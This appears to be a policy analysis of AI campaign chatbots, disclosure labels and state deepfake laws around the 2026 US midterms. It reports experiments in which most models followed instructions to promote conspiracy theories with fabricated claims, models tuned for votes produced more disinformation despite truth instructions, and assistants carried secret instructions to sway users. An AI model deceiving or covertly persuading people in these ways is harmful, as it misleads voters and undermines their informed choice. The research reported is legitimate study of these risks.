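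Some models already behave as though they had such a duty. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When instructed to promote the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among participants who talked with GPT-5.2. The other three models mostly followed their instructions.

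| Model told to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | +23 points |
| Grok 4 | 82% | +21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | −14 |

Among the three models that complied, the one that lied least persuaded the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but the result fits the British finding that fabrication adds little to persuasion when a model can already produce plenty of plausible material. The table also shows that whether a chatbot will mislead voters depends largely on which company's model the campaign chooses. If one model refuses, the campaign can switch to another company's, unless a law or the campaign's own promise prevents it.

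Participants weren't good at noticing which kind of chatbot they had. In the first two experiments, they rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and judged the two chatbots about equally unbiased. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and dropped the conversations in which the chatbot hadn't followed its instructions, the one arguing against the theories scored slightly higher. Both results suggest that a voter couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether an agent is bound by honesty rules.

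### Chatbots tuned to win

A campaign can end up with a dishonest chatbot without deciding to lie, if it keeps adjusting the chatbot toward whatever wins people over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models for success with simulated audiences. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

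The voters were simulated, and real people might not have rewarded the same messages, so the result is better evidence about chatbots than about voters. It also doesn't show that the disinformation produced the extra votes, since the tuning could have changed several things at once. In the British experiments, which used real people, picking the replies with the highest predicted persuasion also lowered accuracy, but by much less. Training models on earlier persuasive conversations made them more accurate. Whether tuning for persuasion makes a chatbot less accurate therefore depends on the method, and a campaign that measures accuracy as well as votes has some chance of avoiding the loss.

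If a campaign could comply with an honesty rule by showing that it had instructed its chatbot to be truthful, all the chatbots in Lin's election experiments would have passed despite their errors. A sound test would sample what the agent tells voters. It would also need to be repeated after each round of tuning, since tuning may make an accurate agent less accurate.

### What free agents can do with downloadable models

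The 2025 preprint of the British study, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, suggests how persuasive an unregulated agent can be with a downloadable model. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, moved people by about 6 points. When a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points. That made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but less persuasive than the March 2025 version, which reached almost 12.

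The method depended partly on the AI companies. The model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. An operator without access to that service would need another model, as well as thousands of conversations with a record of how far each person's opinion had moved. A texting company that holds tens of thousands of conversations a year could easily collect the text, but few voters will rate their opinions for it before and after.

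Free agents can therefore be nearly as persuasive as bound agents, at least when the bound agents use somewhat older commercial models. But free agents can't easily match their accuracy. More than 30% of the small Llama model's claims were inaccurate, and among downloadable models with the same training, larger ones made fewer errors. A group that runs a small model to avoid an AI company's rules would mislead some voters even if it didn't mean to.

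Companies' safeguards did little to restrain the commercial models of that period. Costello and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a version without safeguards, and both promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations in which they were instructed to. The difference in how much they changed people's beliefs could have been due to chance. A campaign not bound by honesty rules therefore had nothing to gain from removing the safeguards. GPT-5.2 shows that stronger safeguards are possible. With a model like that on the market, an honesty rule covering only some agents would have more effect, because a campaign that wanted to lie would have to use a different model.

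### Whether rival chatbots cancel out

The American experiment doesn't support the idea that persuasive agents from both campaigns would offset each other. If equal numbers of Trump and Harris supporters had each talked with the other side's chatbot, the Trump supporters would have moved 3.9 points toward Harris and the Harris supporters 1.5 points toward Trump, for an average shift of 1.2 points toward Harris. But each participant talked with only one chatbot, and the effects could change if people heard from both.

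Costello and colleagues tested something closer to a contest between agents. After a chatbot had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, a second one rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, the first chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points, and the correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, to well below its starting level. In the last experiment, the researchers also sent a correcting chatbot to people who had just heard an accurate chatbot argue against a theory, and their belief stayed low.

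An opposing campaign would find this hard to copy. Before the correction, participants read a notice that the first chatbot might have used false information, and had to confirm that they understood. The second chatbot arrived within minutes and had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the secret instructions. A rival's agent usually won't know what the voter has heard, may reach her a week later or not at all, and has no neutral authority to vouch for it. A law requiring campaigns to keep their chatbots' conversations and give voters a copy would reduce this disadvantage, since a voter could then show one agent what another had told her.

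People's choices about what to share may also favor the accurate side. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post something in the theory's favor fell by 24 percentage points after participants heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it, although private beliefs had moved about as far in both directions. These were stated intentions about mock posts, but if they carry over to real ones, a lie that convinces a voter in a private conversation will spread less than its success with her would suggest.

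Voters might also check claims with their own AI systems. *Verification Required* studies a game in which one AI agent sends another a mix of claims, only some of which the receiver can verify. Each check uses up part of a limited budget, so the receiver must choose which claims to check. In large tournaments across three settings, leading models showed both strengths and weaknesses in judging credibility. A technique the paper calls TOPD made receivers significantly harder to mislead.

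No human voter took part, so we can't tell from the results how many people would check claims. Judging from the game, a free agent facing a voter with a good fact-checker would keep its checkable claims accurate and lie about things that are hard to check, such as what an opponent supposedly promised donors in private. A bound agent can't do this, so its disadvantage would depend on how much of the campaign was about things nobody can look up.

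### From paid conversations to ordinary voters

In all of these experiments with people, researchers arranged the conversations. Participants in the British study, for example, earned a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, though the average conversation lasted seven. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive than a real form of campaign advertising, raising support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. But a campaign can't buy nine minutes of a voter's conversation with a chatbot the way it can buy video ads shown to people who never asked for them.

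*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment from November 2026 that gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose AI assistant to use in daily life. Some of the assistants had secret instructions to argue against the voter's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After five weeks, only a third of these voters had had such a conversation. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, but the figure reached only 60% by the end.

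The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the same subject, held with another group at the end, moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have shifted about 1% of votes, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation 21%. The assistant could persuade people once they were discussing the relevant subject. In a side experiment, similar hidden instructions had a clear effect on opinions of social media when the researchers paid participants to discuss it.

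Campaign chatbots raise politics themselves, but few people answer. The Wisconsin assistant got replies from only about 1% of the people it texted, or a little over 10,000 people. If keeping to accurate claims had lost it two votes in every hundred of those conversations, it would have lost about 200 votes, which could change the result of a very close race but not of most races.

The number of conversations therefore matters at least as much as what the agent says in them. A campaign bound by honesty rules that has a weak case, and so loses a third of its effect per conversation, could make up the loss by holding 50% more conversations. A rule that makes a third of voters stop replying would reduce an honest campaign's total effect by a third, as much as the truth instruction reduced the effect of the chatbots with the worst facts.

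## AI labels and disclosed intent: what compliance costs a campaign

A chatbot with a reasonable case loses little by being accurate, but even a truthful one may lose more by revealing that it is an AI and what its sponsor wants. The label penalty is the trust, appeal or persuasion that a campaign loses by making a required disclosure. In experiments, it ranges from nothing to about half of a message's effect, depending largely on what the campaign must disclose.

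### Labels on candidates' ads

New York University's Center on Technology Policy ran an early test of state-required AI labels shortly before the 2024 election. Scott Brennen, who led the test, described it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched two ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried Michigan's label, which warns that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows things that did not happen. Others carried Florida's, which mentions generative AI but not manipulation, and the rest had no label. The test had more than 1,000 participants, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

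The labels slightly lowered ratings of the candidate who ran the ad. The drop came from viewers who shared the candidate's party or saw an ad with no party affiliation. Brennen suspects that viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that the ratings had little room to fall. The drop can still hurt a campaign, because campaigns use ads to get their own supporters to donate and vote.

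Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when an attack ad had no label. Adding a label lowered the attacker's ratings but didn't change the target's, which the researchers hadn't expected. If an attack had persuaded viewers of something false about the target, they may well have gone on believing it despite the label.

Up to 37% of viewers didn't recall the label. If it had no effect on them, the penalty among the rest was as much as 1.6 times the average. A campaign can therefore reduce its penalty by making the label easy to miss, unless the law sets a minimum size.

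Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a study by the consultants' trade association that reached similar conclusions using a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. The ad had two versions with the same script, one with no AI-generated content and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Separate groups watched each version with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

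Viewers' approval fell sharply as soon as the AI disclosure appeared, although they also began paying closer attention. Trust fell when the disclosure was in large type, but many viewers missed it when the type was small. Viewers who knew more about AI were less likely to report losing trust. The disclosure reduced trust even in the version without AI, so viewers were reacting to the disclosure itself and not to anything odd in the picture or sound.

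The association has opposed disclosure rules, so it has an interest in this result, and Campaigns & Elections reports the direction of the effects but not their size. The university experiment, whose researchers don't sell campaign ads, found effects in the same direction.

### Labels on policy arguments

Written arguments about policy seem to lose much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, later published in *PNAS Nexus*) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans received a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

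The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the data suggest that any loss was no more than about two points. About 95% of participants who saw the label believed it, so they hadn't simply ignored it. Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label were about three points less persuasive than those with the human label.

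A label can make a message seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Labeling the article as generated by ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but didn't measurably change support for it. When the researchers first explained what generative AI was, most of the drop in perceived accuracy disappeared, so the effect may shrink as people get used to the technology.

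Several differences could explain why labels hurt the candidates' ads but not the policy messages. People may treat video as a record of something that happened, so learning that a computer made it removes a reason to believe it. An argument for importing cheaper drugs is just as strong whoever wrote it. The ads also had a sponsor whom viewers could blame for using AI, whereas Gallegos and colleagues asked only about the policy and the message. The wording of the labels may also matter, since "expert AI model" is flattering and "manipulated" is close to an accusation.

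The experiments changed all of these things at once, so they can't show which matters most. Video is probably not the whole explanation. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research firm MediaScience tested four ways of labeling video ads as AI-generated and found no decline in any measure of performance. A company selling a product may have less to lose from such a label than a candidate asking for trust.

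### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

An AI label gives people little new information if they already know they are using a chatbot. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared such a label with a fuller disclosure (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They recruited 1,500 UK adults to talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies that had proved relatively easy to argue for in a large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave the chatbot that study's most persuasive instructions and presented it as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

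One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card, followed by a permanent banner, explaining that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions. The chatbot behaved identically in all three groups because the server never received information about which disclosure a participant had seen.

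| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| It is an AI | 13.1 |
| It is an AI with instructions to change your opinion | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference because participants recognized the chatbot without it. Afterward, at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked with a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group incorrectly remembered seeing a label.

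Disclosing the purpose halved persuasion. Participants who saw the disclosure argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and supported stronger penalties against it by a similar amount. They didn't leave the conversation sooner, and after the two compulsory exchanges they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure.

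Disclosing its purpose in this way would handicap a campaign much more than dropping false claims, which would reduce a highly persuasive chatbot's effect by roughly an eighth. If only one campaign had to disclose its purpose, it would need about twice as many conversations as its rival to move opinion as far.

The figure probably overstates the cost for a campaign that is already open about its aims, because the card also revealed that the chatbot had been told not to admit it was trying to persuade. That would make most people suspicious, but a campaign could delete the instruction and no longer have to disclose it. The chatbots in Lin's election experiments still influenced voters who knew their purpose, though there was no comparison group of voters who didn't know it.

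Making a chatbot less persuasive doesn't necessarily make voters' opinions more accurate, either. The disclosure appeared to reduce the chatbot's effect on all 60 policies, whatever their merits. A voter who discounts a one-sided argument for a bad policy is better off, but she may also discount true information about a good one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether participants' final opinions fitted the facts better.

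### How people judge campaigns that use chatbots

Most voters will hear about political chatbots without talking to one. To find out what voters think of the practice, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people each in the US and the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk with them. The descriptions varied in whether a human or a chatbot would hold the conversation and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

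The table shows how much each feature changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

| Answer | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | +0.02 / −0.03, both within chance | −0.18, within chance / −0.23 |
| Acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
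| Will avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

People thought worse of an organization that used a chatbot, but they were no less willing to talk with it. This eases the worry that an AI notice would make many voters stop replying, though survey answers are weak evidence of how people respond to real texts. People also said they wanted to avoid future contact, which suggests that the notice may hurt the campaign later and may also hurt other campaigns.

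The penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade partly overlapped. In the UK, using a chatbot lowered people's opinion of the organization by about 0.6 points when the aim was to inform, but only about 0.3 when it was to persuade. A campaign that admits it is trying to persuade people therefore loses less by disclosing its AI use than one that says it aims to inform them.

These results are consistent with the chatbot experiment, in which an AI label brought the campaign no penalty. That experiment compared a labeled chatbot with an unlabeled one that nearly everyone recognized as AI, while this one compared a chatbot with a person. Voters seem to dislike the use of AI, and a label adds to the dislike only when they wouldn't otherwise have known. A label would therefore hurt the campaign more on a short text signed "Megan" than in a long conversation with an obvious chatbot, though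 the voter who gets the text also learns more from the label.

### Wording and the truth of the content

Legislatures affect the size of the penalty when they choose a label's wording. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who each saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image. The table shows how much different labels reduced belief in the post's claims, in standard deviations.

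| Label on the post | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Generated using AI | 0.14 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | 0.27 |
| False, with a reference to fact-checkers | 0.23 |
| Digitally altered and could mislead people | 0.28 |
| Generated using AI and could mislead people | 0.34 |

The first three labels come from one experiment and the last two from the other, so small differences between the two sets may mean little. In the first experiment, the word "manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as a plain reference to AI. If the same holds for campaign ads, Michigan's wording would reduce belief in a candidate's ad more than Florida's would.

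The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The effects on belief were also modest, and Wittenberg and colleagues expect them to be smaller on a real social media feed, where a label is easier to miss.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. In practice, labels also appear on accurate material. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false claims paired with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with AI images. Participants seemed to treat the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true, although it described only how the image was made.

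Whether AI labels help voters depends on what campaigns use AI for. The doubt a label adds makes voters' judgments more accurate on average if most labeled ads are deceptive, but less accurate if most are honest ads by candidates who can't afford a film crew.

### Whether unlabeled material gains

A rule that labels only some items could also change what people believe about the rest. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published research on warnings attached to false news. When some stories carried warnings, people trusted the stories without them more, because they assumed those had passed a fact-check. The researchers named this the implied truth effect.

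A voter who sees AI labels on some videos may conclude that an unlabeled one is real footage. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect with images. When AI images carried labels, participants became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Those images were correctly left unlabeled, but participants took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true.

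The evidence is mixed. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that incomplete labeling might make unlabeled material seem authentic, but they also cite research on AI-labeled headlines that gives reason to doubt this. Wang and colleagues looked for a different side effect, a general rise in concern about online misinformation, and didn't find one.

If the effect does carry over to campaigns, a partial rule helps an unregulated group in two ways: the group avoids the label penalty, and its unlabeled ads seem more credible because other ads are labeled. Free agents gained credibility from bound ones in a similar way in the worked example, but here voters may misjudge even authentic material. An ad with real footage can mislead as badly as one made with AI, and an AI-labeling rule would leave it unlabeled.

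### When omitting the label pays

A campaign that cares only about winning will disclose only if the expected sanction for not disclosing, including any damage from exposure, exceeds the label penalty.

Suppose Hale's campaign uses AI to make a video ad that accurately reconstructs last year's flood, and the law requires a label. The numbers are illustrative. The label would reduce the votes the ad wins from 400 to 360, and the campaign values each vote at $50. The fine for omitting the label is $10,000. Filming a similar ad with actors instead of AI would cost an extra $1,500.

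| Choice (illustrative figures) | Value of votes | Expected fine or extra cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the AI ad | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Omit the label, 5% chance of a fine | $20,000 | $500 | $19,500 |
| Omit the label, 30% chance of a fine | $20,000 | $3,000 | $17,000 |
| Film the ad without AI | $20,000 | $1,500 | $18,500 |

With a 5% chance of a fine, the campaign omits the label. The label penalty is $2,000, so the campaign does better by labeling only if the chance of a fine exceeds 20%, or if the fine rises above $40,000 while the chance stays at 5%. If labels on other ads made unlabeled ones more credible and won this ad another 20 votes, the expected fine would have to exceed $3,000 to make labeling the better choice.

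At 30%, the campaign obeys the law by hiring actors instead of using AI. It would label an AI ad only if avoiding AI cost more than the label. Strict enforcement may therefore produce fewer AI ads instead of more labels. Voters lose nothing if the filmed ad is just as accurate, but a poorer campaign might not make the ad at all. This would probably affect challengers more than incumbents. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) estimates that incumbents' campaigns use about 20% less detectable AI content than challengers' do.

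The same reasoning gives very different answers for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot would also win 400 votes. Once a conversation is under way, a notice that the chatbot is an AI barely reduces its persuasiveness, so even a small chance of a fine would make the campaign include it. A full statement of the chatbot's purpose would lose the campaign half those votes, worth $10,000, so even a certain fine of $10,000 would only match the loss. Campaigns will therefore comply most readily with disclosures of what voters already know.

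In practice, sanctions look weak so far. Gueorguieva and colleagues note a lack of litigation under the state laws. They also found no disclosures on 505 campaign posts with images that their software identified as AI-generated, though many of those laws cover only deceptive content.

Exposure for deceptive AI use may not hurt a campaign much either. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports a June 2024 experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some of whom were told about deceptive uses of AI by one party's candidates. Party supporters recognized that their own side had broken a norm, but no group's opinion of the accused party fell significantly. An individual candidate without a strong party brand might suffer more.

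Some campaigns will disclose anyway because they think it is right. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 213 AAPC members. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI and not disclose it, compared with 11% of Democrats. The groups are small, so the gap between the parties is uncertain. But at least four in five consultants in each party didn't call the practice ethical, so most of those who omit a label may be acting against their own view of what is right.

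### Is the penalty just the rule working?

Supporters of labels can reply that labels are meant to carry a penalty. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* calls the voters' reaction fair, because people don't like politicians who use AI to mislead them. On this view, a campaign that fears the label should stop making deceptive ads, and its lost votes are no more unjust than a fine for fraud.

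The reply holds for a candidate who invents an opponent's words. Wittenberg and colleagues' results support it, since labeling misleading images made people believe those images less. If the penalty fell only on deceptive campaigns, a larger one would be better for voters.

But labels hurt honest campaigns too. In the New York University experiment, they hurt candidates whether their use of AI was deceptive or harmless, according to Slashdot. The consultants' study found a loss of trust in an ad that contained no AI-generated content. A labeled ad would therefore probably lose votes whether it showed an accurate reconstruction of a flood or a fabricated confession.

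Voters do see a difference between these uses, but it is too small to support the reply. In a separate survey, Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,199 Americans whether various campaign uses of AI violated norms.

| Use of AI by a campaign | Share who call it a norm violation |
|---|---|
| Deceptive deepfake attacking an opponent | 68% |
| Harmless deepfake | 57% |
| Writing campaign material | 55% |
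| Transcription | 53% |

More than half of respondents objected even to using AI for transcription. A label that discloses only the use of AI therefore triggers disapproval that has little to do with deception, and voters can't tell from it whether the use was harmless or harmful.

Requiring labels only on deceptive ads would spare honest campaigns, and most states with labeling rules have taken this approach. But it was the least popular option in the New York University experiment, where participants preferred labels on every use of AI. It also relies on campaigns to announce that their own ads show something that never happened, and a campaign willing to deceive voters is the least likely to do so. Honest and dishonest ads would then both appear without a label.

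A better design might separate disclosure of AI use from warnings about deception. Campaigns could put a short, neutral notice on every ad made with AI, which would hurt them less than the word "manipulated". An election office, a platform or another third party would add a warning to the ads that mislead. The neutral notice would still hurt honest campaigns somewhat, but the more damaging warning would no longer depend on deceptive campaigns reporting themselves.

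## State AI-disclosure laws in the 2026 US midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns used AI-generated ads on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 elections. Spending in 2026 came to $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). State laws required labels on only some of these ads, depending on where the ad ran, which office was at stake, how near the election was and how realistic the ad looked.

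### What the states require

With no federal rule, 31 states had passed laws by June 2026 on election deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures in reporting that 28 of the 31 required disclosure. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas instead banned certain deepfakes, even labeled ones.

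Louisiana's law, passed in June 2026, requires a clear AI warning on certain ads that falsely depict a candidate, but it excludes candidates for federal office. If the ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, leaving out the warning can bring a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison or both. A separate law requires campaign callers who use AI to copy a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start of the call or risk a fine of up to $2,500, rising to $5,000 for later violations. This rule doesn't apply to an AI agent that phones voters in an invented voice.

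Maryland's ban took effect on June 1, 2026, and carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person used the deepfake knowingly or recklessly to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing someone's vote. They must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition, and the law doesn't define harm. Misleading voters about a candidate isn't necessarily enough. Louisiana's rule is easier to enforce because anyone can see whether an ad has a label, but a campaign can comply with it and still show voters something that never happened.

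MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* explains that most states with time limits apply their laws only in the last 90 days before an election. For the midterms, that period began on August 5. Texas uses 30 days, so its ban began on October 4.

In June, a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that the ads drew about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. There is no sign that the group chose June to avoid the ban, which applies only shortly before an election, but any group could avoid it by posting early. The short window does at least cover the weeks when the target has the least time to reply.

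Most of these laws exempt obvious satire, and they typically exempt news organizations and platforms. Some punish only people who intended to deceive, while others also punish people who should have known the material was fake. Even specialists classify the laws differently. MultiState lists Oregon among the states that ban deceptive deepfakes outright, but the National Conference of State Legislatures does not. Few voters could tell whether a particular ad needed a label.

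### What the courts and Washington have done

California passed three relevant laws in 2024, and courts have blocked the two with the widest reach. One prohibited knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about an election. A federal judge suspended much of it in October 2024 because it probably violated the First Amendment. The other required social media platforms to block such content. A court struck it down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*.

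WashU Law reports no ruling against the third law, which requires political committees to label ads that AI has generated or substantially altered. That leaves California with a rule for committees, but much of the AI material voters see comes from other people. In the spring 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, for example, a supporter of the candidate Spencer Pratt made the best-known AI video, which showed Pratt as Batman.

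Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates, even labeled ones, if the person spreading them intends to hurt the candidate or influence the election. Opponents have challenged the ban under the First Amendment. In July 2026 MultiState still listed Minnesota's law as a prohibition but listed the laws in California and Hawaii as blocked. If other courts follow the California rulings, states will find it easier to regulate official campaigns than everyone else, and legislatures will have difficulty closing some of the gaps in coverage.

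Congress could set a national rule but hasn't. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski proposed national labels for AI ads in the 2024 AI Transparency in Elections Act, which did not become law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the states' rules on AI ads stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

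### How many ads had a label

On September 4, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported finding at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million in spending. Of these ads, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Republican candidates or pro-Republican groups sponsored 80% of the ads, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%.

The project published its first count in May. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the ads had run in 34 states by the October update.

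| Date of the count | AI ads found | Spending | Ads with an AI label | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |

Deck's post-election figure of $187 million comes from Poynter, a journalism institute, and is not broken down by label. Deck also reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, which is hard to reconcile with the October count. The project would have had to find about 200 more ads in a month, all Republican, to raise the Republican share from 81% to 90%. The 90% may refer to spending, which was already 88% Republican in October.

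Part of the fall in labeling probably comes from a change in how the Wesleyan Media Project found ads, rather than from growing disregard for the rules. In May the project relied mainly on news reports and on searches for ads with an AI disclaimer, so it found labeled ads most easily. Its staff had only just begun checking other ads for signs of AI. By September they had added many ads they had spotted themselves, which are more likely to be unlabeled.

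The change between September and October is harder to explain this way. The project added 56 ads, and its percentages imply that only eight or nine of them had labels. If the laws were the main reason campaigns used labels, the labeled share should have risen once the 90-day windows opened in August. The comparison is rough because the ads are grouped by when researchers found them, not when they first ran. Many of the earlier ads also ran before primaries, when some states' rules already applied. Still, the count gives no sign that campaigns became more likely to label their ads as the election approached.

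The September figures also show that sponsors spent about $550,000 on each unlabeled ad, compared with $350,000 on each labeled one. Some states' label rules don't apply to Senate races, which attract some of the largest budgets, so this difference doesn't mean that labels discourage spending.

### What a missing label can mean

An ad without a label isn't necessarily illegal. It may have run in a state with no disclosure law, before the law's pre-election window opened, or in a congressional race that the state's law doesn't cover. It may be satire. Many laws also don't cover harmless AI-generated background shots, such as two people shaking hands. The Kansas Press Association points out that Wesleyan's count includes uses of AI other than deceptive impersonation and doesn't measure how many ads broke a law or misled anyone.

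The count also misses ads. The Texas Tribune (2026) found blurred signs, an oddly folded flag and unnatural movements in a Texas primary ad that showed the candidate Wesley Hunt at a polling place. A more careful ad-maker would leave fewer clues that AI was used, and the Tribune noted that detection software can make mistakes. Because labeled ads are easier to find than well-made unlabeled ones, the true share of AI ads without a label is probably higher than 73%.

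The project covered ads on broadcast television, streaming and digital platforms, so its figures don't include text messages or chatbot conversations. Nobody has a comparable count of how many political AI agents told voters in 2026 that they were AI.

A missing label is as hard for voters to interpret as it is for researchers. A Louisiana voter who sees a warning on a fabricated video of a mayoral candidate may reasonably assume that an unlabeled video of a congressional candidate is real. She would be misjudging what the rule covers, the mistake that did the most harm in the worked example. Other voters may decide to believe nothing, a worry that Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, expresses in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). A campaign with accurate ads would then lose credibility because of ads it didn't make.

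### The complaint against Bruce Blakeman

New York law requires political communications to disclose their use of AI, but an ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, doesn't mention it. In the 43-second ad, two AI-generated figures introduce themselves as Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor and Blakeman's opponent, and have a conversation that makes them look bad. Small text throughout states that Blakeman's campaign paid for the ad. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) described the ad on September 25.

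The New York State Democratic Party had complained to the state's Board of Elections in August that Blakeman's use of AI in his ads broke the law. Goldin's report includes no defense from his campaign, which did not immediately respond to her request for comment. The campaign had named the sponsor, which met only one of the two parts of the duty to reveal who is speaking.

The August filing gave the board more than two months to act before the election, but voters could still see a Blakeman ad with no AI label in late September. A fine after the vote can deter future campaigns, but it comes too late to inform those who have already voted that the people in the park were not real.

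### Oregon's investigation of Jonathan Lockwood

Oregon has required campaigns to disclose AI-manipulated images since 2024, but the law went untested until Jonathan Lockwood ran in the 2026 Republican primary for a seat in Congress. Lockwood posted a series of unlabeled AI videos on social media. In one, Representative Janelle Bynum, the Democrat who held the seat, hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek menace terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. That video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by early July, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026).

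Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in a neighboring district, asked the state to investigate on May 15, four days before the primary. Lockwood lost to Patti Adair, who won 60% of the vote. The investigation was still open on July 9. If the state decides that Lockwood broke the law, it can take him to court, where a judge can fine him up to $10,000.

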